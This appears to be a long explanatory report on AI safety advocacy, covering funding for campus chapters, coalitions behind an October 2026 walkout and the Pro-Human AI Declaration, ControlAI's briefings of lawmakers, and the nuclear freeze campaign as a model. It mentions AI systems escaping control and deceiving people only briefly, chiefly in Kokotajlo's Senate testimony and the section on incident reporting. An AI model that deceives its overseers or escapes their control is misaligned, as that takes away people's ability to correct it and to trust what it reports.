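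*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, and that groups short of money stop attempting ambitious things. Gates founded one of these groups, so this isn't a neutral assessment, and most of the groups in the roundup wrote their own descriptions. Under American law, Humans in Control can use tax-deductible donations for training and public education, but it needs a separate fund, whose donors get no deduction, for work aimed at candidates. The group accepts money from employees of the leading AI companies, but not from their founders or top executives.

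Humans in Control applied on the funding site Manifund for at least $25,000 to start four campus chapters with unpaid student leaders, the first at the University of Virginia. That is $6,250 per chapter. Each chapter would usually get about $2,000 to begin with, and most of the rest would go on training and travel. At $25,000, the programme would cost $625 per active volunteer if each chapter still had ten at the end of the year, and $3,125 if each had only two. Humans in Control plans to count active volunteers and trained leaders, and to move the money elsewhere if too few students keep coming.

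## Can people with different worries about AI act together?

People with different worries about AI can act together if they share a demand. In 2026 unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations endorsed the same set of principles, and nurses and climate activists backed the same walkout. Staying together is harder. Humans First, which tried to unite left and right in one organisation, split about a month after its public launch. The broad alliances of 2026 also don't seem to have had to decide yet what to give up to get a law passed, which is their hardest decision.

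### How a coalition forms

Suppose Ruth, the invented billing clerk, wants her state senate to make companies get a person's consent before they clone a voice. Her group is too small to win alone, so she approaches a Baptist church and a local branch of a nurses' union. The pastor knows three elderly people who lost savings to fake calls. The nurses fear that someone will use a doctor's cloned voice to phone in a prescription. Each group can defend the bill to its own members with a reason they already accept, without adopting the other groups' reasons.

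They then divide the work. The church has a hall and 400 people on a Sunday, the union has a lobbyist who knows the committee chair, and somebody in Ruth's group can explain how cloning works. They also agree on what not to discuss. The union is backing a candidate for governor whom most of the congregation dislikes, so nobody mentions the election at joint meetings.

If the three groups work together only until the senate votes, they are a coalition on one bill. Such a coalition needs little trust, and one helped persuade the US Senate to drop a ban on state AI laws in 2025. A joint lawsuit is similar. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a November case brought by four nonprofits, which need to agree on little beyond the case. A standing alliance continues from one campaign to the next, usually with its own staff, while its members keep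 their own names and policies. In a merged movement, members share a strategy and an identity, so each has to answer for what the others say.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is the example AI campaigners cite most. In 1980, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people had avoided earlier campaigns because they opposed single weapons with technical arguments. Lovely (2026) recounts in *Freeze AI!* that the proposal won 59 per cent of the vote in three Massachusetts districts, in areas that Ronald Reagan carried. It eventually united pacifists, retired admirals, labour unions and people who mainly wanted a balanced budget. The historian Henry Maar considers religious groups its most important backers.

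A demand that simple holds a coalition together partly because it leaves difficult questions open, and critics object to that. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the National Walkout to Freeze AI, took the word "freeze" from the nuclear freeze campaign and used that campaign's 1982 march in New York as a model. It lists 22 partners, including one union, National Nurses United; environmental groups such as the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch; and youth groups such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow. Three of the partners, Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI risk.

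*Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), the sign-up form for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recruited organisers, states the demand most clearly. It calls for AI development to pause until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. Every partner could find its own concern in that demand. But "a plan" is a weaker condition than the broad scientific consensus that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement required, and the partners could easily disagree about whether a particular plan was good enough to end the pause.

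The appeal to the public was just as broad. In an earlier version of its walkout page, Irreplaceable promised not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". Before the Boston-area walkout, NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as likely topics for the speakers.

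The record is weakest on turnout, because Irreplaceable doesn't seem to have published a national total. KQED reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If each of the 50 cities and campuses had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200, though some campuses may have drawn many more. A March protest by Stop the AI Race in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. So the walkout's long list of partners didn't produce a bigger crowd there, although the walkout was on a Tuesday and the March protest was on a Saturday.

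As far as the public record shows, the partners haven't explained what they gained or gave up. The table's entries on this are inferences from the demand and from what these groups usually campaign for.

| Partners | Likely gain | Likely concession |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Allies for public oversight of AI, including in hospitals | A demand about AI development, with nothing specific on patient care |
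| Environmental groups | Young recruits and a national stage for anger at data centres | Association with warnings of human extinction |
| Youth groups | A cause with events on members' own campuses | Little, beyond time and attention |
| AI safety groups | A pause as the headline demand, backed by much larger organisations | A demand that also covers shared benefits and doesn't mention a treaty |

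The missing treaty matters because Forsberg's freeze was meant to bind both superpowers, so supporters had an answer when asked about the Soviet Union. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the students' demand as a national freeze, and a sceptic would ask about China.

The list includes no obviously conservative organisation. Shared politics probably made the partners quicker to agree, but it also makes the walkout weak evidence that people with very different politics can work together.

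Irreplaceable has yet to do the harder bargaining over a shared federal agenda. Its *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for bringing workers, parents, teachers and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations to write one. The group wants every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in 2028, which it defines as public decisions about where AI gets used, an economy that works for everyone, and preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. This slowdown is narrower than the freeze the marchers demanded, so partners who want all AI development to stop may eventually be disappointed.

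### Shared principles and a standing alliance

A politically broader group had already agreed on a much longer text. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which contains 33 principles. Participants wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!

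Some of the principles would be easy for almost anyone to accept. In the institute's polling, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Other principles are more demanding, such as criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. But endorsing a principle doesn't oblige a union to spend money on it or a pastor to preach about it, and a legislator can't tell from a list of 33 which one to pass first.

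The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a similar name but is a separate body. It launched on 15 September 2026 (Project Liberty, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI*, 2026). It is a standing alliance of more than 50 organisations with a chief executive. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and the Canadian research institute Mila. Its members include the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital, so it looks better suited to influencing policymakers directly than to mobilising large protests.

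The Pro-Human AI Coalition divides its work into five parts: coordinating policy, working with countries other than the United States and China, testing messages, shaping markets, and designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". The last part could cause trouble, because someone who joined a walkout calling for a freeze on AI may not want to join an alliance that plans to build it. The coalition is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge its results.

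### Left and right in one organisation

Humans First attempted something closer to a merged movement. Joe Allen, a writer who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, discussed the idea in 2025 with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, which then incubated the group and lent it money. It launched in March 2026 with two political wings under one nonpartisan name. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right wing, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the left.

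Their shared demand, that politicians refuse money from 11 AI companies and their big investors, was well chosen. It suits a left that dislikes billionaires and a right that dislikes Big Tech, and it requires no agreement on how to regulate AI. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that McCoy told a meeting in a Manhattan church that people could fight over their other differences later, so long as they weren't living under Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

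The reports of that meeting show how hard it is to judge an audience's political mix. NBC News reported close to 75 New Yorkers with many different political views, while Spitfire News counted just over 50 people and thought they leaned liberal. All three organisers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, and Allen sat in a back corner.

Opponents attacked the alliance itself. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a disguised way for effective altruists to reach conservatives. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, shared the article during the meeting, in a post that got more than 21 million views. The Center for AI Safety did have a role, and an organiser told reporters about it when asked. But Allen had campaigned against transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits, long before Humans First existed, and he denied that anyone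 had recruited him as a stooge.

In April Humans First became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer and began spinning off its left wing. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Kremer said that leaders need their members' trust, and that formal ties to the other side make that trust harder to keep. According to the article, the attacks also played a significant part in the decision. McCoy later left, and so did Allen, who had wanted a group outside both parties. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Humans First in March, was leading Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally by October.

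The split didn't stop people from protesting together. In July a residents' group in New Jersey joined Humans First's national day of protest to oppose a local data centre. Some progressives had emailed Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the event, because they were worried about Humans First's politics. Spaziani kept the focus on the data centre, and more than 30 Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties marched. Most seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name. Neighbours trying to stop one building apparently found it easier to ignore national politics than two sets of professional activists did, though this was one small protest.

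Encode, a youth-led group, works on different worries about AI and changes its allies from campaign to campaign. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, aged 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. In January 2025, Encode and two other groups filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, accusing the companion app Replika of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. The same year, Encode co-sponsored SB 53, helping a legislator shape and promote the bill. California's governor signed the bill, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

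A student who comes to Encode because of chatbots therefore finds a group that also works on catastrophic risk. This gives some reason to hope that one worry can lead to another, but SB 53 doesn't show how many young members came to worry about catastrophic risk this way, since a small professional staff can lobby for a bill without them. Encode isn't on Irreplaceable's list of walkout partners.

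### Where the demands conflict

Parents' groups want to protect children, but they and their allies disagree about how. Class Size Matters' *News from our anti-AI rally* describes an April protest asking New York's mayor to pause AI in classrooms. On the same day, the children's advocacy group Fairplay published a letter calling for a five-year moratorium on AI in schools, and its signatories included more than 200 organisations. But the American Federation of Teachers, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, has accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy that trains teachers to use AI. The union and the parents can both support limits on companion chatbots, but they would struggle to write a joint policy on AI in schools.

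Child safety also conflicts with privacy. Humans First backed a Florida bill that would bar children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's permission. To enforce such a rule, companies may have to check everyone's age, possibly by collecting identity documents. At the Manhattan meeting, nearly everybody raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them. Spitfire News pointed out that the organisers were asking the same people to support laws that could increase surveillance. A bill could limit the harm to privacy by forbidding companies to keep the documents, but some privacy campaigners would still oppose it.

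Faith groups bring members, buildings and moral authority. MIT's office for religious, spiritual and ethical life hosted the workshop for the walkout, according to *Radius Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (MIT, 2026). Many religious campaigners fear that AI will replace human relationships or encourage people to think they can improve on God's creation. The Institute for Family Studies wants AI to work for the good of the family. Its progressive allies can share that aim, but they may well disagree with it about a law that lets officials decide which online material is bad for families.

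Artists and extinction campaigners oppose the same companies, but a company could settle with the artists alone. Artists mostly want companies to ask permission and pay before using their work, voices or faces, so a licensing deal could satisfy them while the company carries on developing more powerful models. A freeze would stop new models, but it wouldn't pay anyone for the work already used to build existing ones.

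People who live near a planned data centre want it stopped, and they have powerful allies in both parties. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) cites New York's statewide moratorium as a sign of how fast they are winning. *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) describes a September bus tour against data centres, which would make tight races harder for Republican candidates. But construction unions often want the jobs, and a company refused permission in one county can apply in the next. If it does, the neighbours still get what they wanted, but a campaigner worried about losing control of AI gains very little.

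### The old quarrel

People who stress AI's present harms and people who stress the risk of extinction have distrusted each other for years. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. Experiments since then have found that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. That doesn't settle whether the two camps can be allies, because an activist may accept the finding and still object to the other camp's funding sources.

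People with different worries about AI also disagree about facts. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy discusses the charge that the American left has made itself irrelevant by dismissing AI as "fancy autocomplete". Allies with different priorities can compromise by putting two demands in one bill. Compromise is harder when they disagree about whether AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic, because people who think it isn't tend to hear extinction warnings as free advertising for the companies.

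The quarrel shows signs of easing. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and many other groups issued a joint plan centred on present harms. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported that effort, arguing that affected communities should decide how AI is used and whether some kinds should be used at all. Two of the plan's backers, Ekō and the Economic Security Project, later endorsed the Future of Life Institute's declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). So did Public Citizen, which also joined the walkout, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute backed the 2025 plan but isn't among the organisations listed under the declaration.

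Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) offers a way for people with different worries about AI to cooperate. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group, says that nobody should trust AI executives to write the rules, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. Greer wants strict regulation that addresses existing harm and prevents future harm. The statement also opposes rules that would undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Many people worried about losing control of AI want to restrict the most capable open-source models, because no one can recall a model once it is public. The two sides could still campaign together for liability or independent testing.

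### A way in, or off the list?

McCoy and John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, argue that present harms are the way to get people concerned about larger risks. Sherman cares most about extinction but told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". McCoy thinks that problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres share one cause, a small group of unrestrained billionaires. On this view, a nurse who objects to management imposing AI on a hospital already understands the main reason to object to a company imposing superintelligence on everyone. McCoy also argues that Congress will write its AI laws for whichever constituencies turn up, and that people worried about extinction are too few to match the industry's money on their own.

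The analogy between the nurse and superintelligence is incomplete, because making billionaires accountable wouldn't by itself make an advanced AI system controllable. A publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of such a system.

Others, including the commentator Anton Leicht, fear that extinction risk will be dropped from a long list of demands. Suppose a coalition takes five demands to a Senate committee: notice of layoffs, limits on companion chatbots, protection from higher electricity bills, payment for artists, and licences for the most advanced models. The chair will accept only two. Four of the five partners would give up the licences before their own demand, and the AI companies would probably fight the licences hardest, so the licences could be dropped without any partner betraying another.

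Safety groups could refuse to support a bill without the licences, but that threat works only if the other partners need their support. They have some leverage. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign about AI in five states. But that leverage could also make nurses and parents suspect that donors will protect their own priority and give up everyone else's. A less divisive tactic is to choose rules that several partners already want. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, would help both a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot and a researcher looking for early signs that AI systems are escaping control.

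So far, coalitions have kept concern about extinction in their written statements. Irreplaceable defines its slowdown in terms of existential risk, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration puts keeping humans in charge first among its five themes. The concern has been less prominent in public campaigning. Humans First began as an AI safety project but had turned largely to data centres by the summer, although Kremer was still making the wider case for AI safety to members of Congress. One sign outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Other partners give up almost nothing by keeping a sentence about extinction in a declaration, but they might have to drop one of their own demands to keep it in a bill.

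## How can technical researchers work with civic groups?

Technical researchers probably help civic groups most when they supply something the group lacks, such as a checked figure or an expert witness, and let the group decide what to ask for. In AI, briefing legislators has the best record so far. More than 125 British lawmakers publicly support ControlAI's campaign, though the government still opposes the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Scientists who speak out also seem to lose less public trust than many of them fear.

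### Explaining, training and checking

The simplest thing researchers can do is explain the evidence to people in places where they already gather. The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American nonprofit, does this in public libraries. *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), its training slides for librarians, reports that it had run more than 50 library workshops for over 1,000 people, or about 20 at a time. Chicago Public Library offered one version to the general public and another to older adults, and told both groups that they didn't need to know anything about AI.

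The project sums up its approach as knowledge, then opinion, then voice. The last step is the least certain, because the project doesn't seem to have published how many people took action after a workshop. Its training for librarians may matter more, because librarians can hold more discussions without a visiting speaker. The project's WebJunction webinar, *Intentional AI conversations at your library*, encourages librarians to host such discussions so that communities can decide for themselves what a good future with AI would be.

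Volunteers who speak in public need practice as well as facts. On PauseAI's online forum, two outreach organisers, Ben and Severin, ran sessions where people rehearsed telling a stranger about extinction risk. A researcher could play the stranger, ask hard questions and correct the answers.

Researchers can also check a campaign's claims, which often takes only arithmetic. Residents of Cerrillos, in Chile, found in Google's own filing that a planned data centre could use 169 litres of water a second. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* put this at more than a thousand times what the whole population used. Andy Masley, a former physics teacher, realised that this couldn't be right, because it meant that each of the 80,000 or so residents used less than a fifth of a litre a day. The comparison had mixed up litres and cubic metres, and Hao corrected it. The error didn't affect the residents'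 own figure, but a company could have used it to discredit them.

### Briefing legislators

ControlAI began emailing British parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. In the spring of 2025, Ben and Severin counted 31 public supporters from 70 meetings. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters from more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7 per cent of MPs were supporters.

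Among those who met ControlAI and hadn't already supported it, a little under half signed, which is a high rate for a statement that mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Dividing 125 by 160 would overstate how persuasive the meetings are, because some people signed without one.

García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an MP typically has three to five staff, who are mostly busy with constituents, so hardly anyone in the office has time to study AI. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Many were glad to have 45 minutes to ask basic questions.

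García Martínez opens meetings with politicians by showing them the 2023 extinction statement and the names under it, and waits while they read. If she began by asserting that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. Signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio therefore influence these meetings without attending them.

In Canada a researcher, Samuel Buteau, does the briefing. ControlAI says he was a senior safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec research institute, where he worked with Bengio. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, written as Ishual (2026), he counts more than 135 Canadian lawmakers briefed since July 2025 and more than 40 who publicly support the campaign. That is roughly 30 per cent of those briefed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The rates aren't really comparable because the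 Canadian statement only became public in June 2026, but they don't suggest that a briefer needs a research career to succeed.

Citizens play a smaller part in ControlAI's campaign than in most campaigns. Its British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza attributes about five to ten signatures to them. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. Emails may still make politicians more willing to accept a meeting, and they take far less staff time than meetings do.

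None of this has yet changed the law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused, and backbench bills rarely become law without its help.

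One reason may be that ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while the AI industry meets ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry or its supporters and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, so the number doesn't prove improper influence, but it suggests that they hear the industry's arguments most.

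The same analysis compares nine British campaigns and ranks ControlAI among the fastest recruiters. Its authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, achieved the best results. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Climate change was much better known than superintelligence is now, so ControlAI had a harder start. But the comparison suggests that briefings get signatures quickly and that passing a law may also require many constituents to get involved.

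### Testifying and founding an organisation

Testimony, unlike a private briefing, goes on the record and lets opponents ask questions. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti credits ControlAI's work with leading to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where the witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the AI researcher David Krueger. House of Commons of Canada records show that another witness, Gabriel Alfour, told MPs he was chief technology officer of an AI safety research firm and had helped found ControlAI. He was right to mention both roles, because a committee that mistakes a campaigner for a neutral expert will feel misled when it finds out.

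Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. His testimony is a good example of technical evidence that a layperson can follow (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that if companies automate AI research, the humans in charge would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the staff's own explanations. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10 per cent. He also complained that the testing organisation METR was given only six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

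Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal (Democracy Now!, *David Krueger*), has founded a nonprofit campaign group called Evitable. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he told Canadian MPs that he had initiated the 2023 extinction statement. Evitable argues that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice". It set out to explain AI risk in the media, test messages, form partnerships with existing civic groups and train people to speak about the subject.

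Krueger's reputation is a large part of what Evitable offers. On Evitable's early fundraising page, one donor described doing two hours of research and cited Krueger's credentials as a reason for giving. But a professor's reputation doesn't provide members, and partnering in Irreplaceable's October walkout gave Evitable access to much larger groups. Evitable doesn't seem to have published how many advocates it has trained.

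| Role | Example | What the researcher supplies | What the civic group supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining evidence | AI Safety Awareness Project | A plain account of AI and its risks | A room, regular visitors and their trust |
| Training speakers | Practice sessions on PauseAI's forum | Hard questions and corrections | Volunteers, and the questions their neighbours ask |
| Checking claims | Water figures for Cerrillos | Arithmetic and a second look at the source | Local documents, and a willingness to correct mistakes |
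| Briefing legislators | Buteau in Canada | Technical answers | Staff to arrange meetings, and letters from constituents |
| Testifying | Canadian hearings | Evidence that stands up to questions | The lobbying that gets a hearing called |
| Founding a group | Evitable | A reputation and a public voice | Members, through partners |

### Messengers people already trust

A professor may be the wrong person to explain AI to a rural congregation, even if the explanation is good. A communications strategist in Washington has founded a project to build networks of messengers whom such communities already trust. The strategist argues that congregations, working-class communities and rural people have plenty of evidence that AI systems aren't trustworthy but no say in governing them. Usually, experts are the ones expected to bring the evidence, while the congregation listens. The project is new and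 has no published results, so the best evidence on trusted messengers comes from subjects other than AI.

In 2018 a team led by Ronald Victor reported a trial with 319 Black men who had high blood pressure and were regulars at 52 barbershops in and around Los Angeles. All the barbers encouraged their customers to look after their health. In some shops, chosen at random, they also introduced customers to a pharmacist who prescribed medicine in the shop. The men talked to the pharmacist because they trusted their barbers. After six months, systolic blood pressure had fallen by 27 points in the shops with a pharmacist and by 9 in the others.

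Sometimes the expert is also the trusted messenger. Katharine Hayhoe is a climate scientist and an evangelical Christian. She and two colleagues reported in 2019 that students at evangelical colleges were more likely to accept climate change after watching one of her recorded lectures. An AI researcher who grew up on a farm or sings in a church choir may help a campaign among farmers or churchgoers more than a famous researcher would.

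AI campaigners have few specific remedies to offer. A pastor can suggest that families agree on a password to protect against voice cloning, but there is no comparable precaution against loss of control over AI.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze shows how widely a researcher's idea can spread once civic groups adopt it. Randall Forsberg started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm in 1968, became a researcher there, and later studied defence policy at MIT. In December 1979 she told a conference of peace groups in Louisville that they would be stronger if they united behind one demand. She drafted the demand with advice from the groups and published it in 1980 as the four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*.

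Forsberg supplied the technical case. She argued, for example, that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit, because any missile test that inspectors saw would be a violation. Other people did most of the organising. Randy Kehler, a peace activist in western Massachusetts, helped put the idea on the ballot there in November 1980 and later ran the national campaign. Religious peace groups printed and distributed the call. Doctors gave talks on what a single bomb would do to the city where they were speaking.

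In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze. On 12 June about a million people rallied in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, voters in nine states approved freeze measures and voters in Arizona rejected one.

Congress was slower. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, though some organisers had planned to spend longer building local support first. The House of Representatives defeated a freeze by 204 votes to 202 that August. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but with an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow. The resolution wasn't binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the development of the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the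 freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, even though polls had found that more than 70 per cent of Americans favoured one.

Historians disagree about what the movement achieved after that. Lawrence Wittner gives it a lot of credit for pushing Reagan towards arms control, which led to the 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Others explain Reagan's shift without crediting the movement. Beth Fischer emphasises his alarm in late 1983 at how close the superpowers might have come to accidental war, and Paul Lettow argues that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was also far more willing to negotiate than his predecessors.

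These explanations can each be partly true. A president who privately disliked nuclear weapons may have found it easier to say so once millions of voters agreed. The freeze never happened, so the movement is better evidence that public pressure can change what politicians are willing to discuss than that it can win a specific treaty. It is also good evidence for Forsberg's method, which was to write a proposal short enough for a town meeting to vote on and accept that the people voting would adapt it.

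### Jargon and lost uncertainty

AI researchers often lose an audience within a minute. García Martínez advises against terms like "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", and warns that people have unstated assumptions. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. Some people assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone. A staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A researcher who starts with technical evidence of deception will not change any of these beliefs.

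Plain language can mislead when a campaign drops the uncertainty along with the jargon. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, carries the headline that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement ranked AI alongside nuclear war as a priority but didn't call the two risks equally large, and many signatories would probably disagree about that. *Cheat sheet*, a volunteer's notes for meeting legislators, suggests quoting a 10 to 25 per cent chance of civilisational catastrophe from Anthropic's chief executive. That is one man's estimate, and a legislator who later finds the 5 per cent median from the big survey of AI researchers may wonder what else the volunteer left out.

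An accurate message needn't be longer. "Hundreds of AI scientists want this treated as seriously as nuclear war" would fit in the same headline and is much closer to what they signed. Campaigners sometimes resist such changes because they expect the stronger version to work better, so it helps to agree before publication that the researcher can correct statements of fact.

Some researchers also treat a civic group as an audience. Suppose one comes to Ruth's group in Ohio, talks for 40 minutes about superintelligence and leaves. The group wanted to know whether its voice-cloning bill should cover recordings that people had posted online themselves, but nobody asked. García Martínez advises people meeting politicians to ask about the politician's book, because everyone wants to talk about their own, and the same advice applies to civic groups.

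### Does advocacy damage a scientist's credibility?

Many scientists worry that people will stop trusting their research if they campaign. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in a 2017 study of 1,235 Americans, who each read a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In different versions, the scientist reported a finding, described the risks, urged action in general or recommended a particular policy. People found him about equally credible in every version except the one calling for more nuclear power plants, where they found him less credible.

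Taking sides between parties looks riskier. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and Floyd Jiuyun Zhang later showed the endorsement to a randomly chosen part of a large sample of Americans. Trump supporters who saw it trusted Nature much less than those who didn't, and were over a third less likely to ask for its articles on Covid vaccines. Biden supporters hardly changed their views. AI researchers can therefore probably recommend a policy such as incident reporting safely, but if they endorse a candidate they may lose the trust of the other candidate's supporters.

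Most people seem to want scientists to take part in public life. In a survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, 83 per cent agreed that scientists should communicate with the public, and a narrow majority, 52 per cent, agreed that they should be more involved in policymaking. People who support involvement in general may be less supportive when a scientist disagrees with them.

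These studies measured the public's trust, not a scientist's standing with colleagues. Carl Sagan is the usual warning about the latter. The US National Academy of Sciences declined to admit him in 1992, perhaps partly because he was so famous on television. But a 2008 study of French scientists found that those who did public outreach had better publication records than those who didn't. This may be because successful scientists get more invitations, and giving a public lecture is much safer than leading a march. Still, there is little sign that outreach ruins careers.

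Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI researchers, and there are reasons to expect a different result. Americans already view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, and many AI researchers work for the companies they warn about. Audiences may care more about who pays a researcher than about what the researcher recommends.

### Sharing decisions

AIDS activists showed that laypeople can help direct technical work as well as support it. In the late 1980s, members of ACT UP, a protest group, taught themselves virology and the design of clinical trials. They objected to rules that made patients give up other medicines to join a trial, and some researchers came to agree that such rules also produced worse evidence, because desperate patients broke them in secret. By the early 1990s, activists had places on the committees that planned federally funded AIDS trials.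 But the sociologist Steven Epstein, who studied them, found that the activists who had learned the science drifted away from those who hadn't. Some of those who had learned it left in 1992 to form a separate organisation.

Dutch universities have science shops, which began in the 1970s. A residents' group or union brings a question, and students and staff research it for little or no money. Because the group chooses the question, the research is likely to address its concerns. An AI science shop could test whether a landlord's screening software treats tenants fairly, or review a data centre's planning application.

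Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* recommends close collaboration through direct human contact and frequent communication. It favours this over the growing range of automated tools for public engagement, including chatbots that stand in for participants. Researchers can't learn from a chatbot what a congregation will tolerate, even if its constant availability makes it tempting to use.

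Ruth's group and a researcher could settle most of this in one short conversation. The group decides what the bill should do. The researcher can remove any false factual claim but can't veto the demand, and either can disagree with the other in public. They share the credit, and the researcher attends ordinary meetings as well as public events. If it then turns out that the bill wouldn't stop a scammer calling from abroad, the researcher tells the group before the senate committee finds out, and the group decides whether to change the bill.

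## What have protests and public pressure achieved?

Public pressure has helped stop or delay dozens of American data centres and keep states free to write their own AI laws. Street protests against AI have achieved less. The largest have grown from a handful of people in 2023 to between several hundred and 1,000 in November 2026, but none has clearly changed a law or a company's plans.

### From two people to several hundred

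PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May 2023, very probably made no difference to Britain's decision to hold an AI summit, which was announced two weeks later. PauseAI (2023) had asked governments to hold a summit on AI's risks and to pause development until they were prepared, so the announcement met one of its two demands. But by then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the day after the protest.

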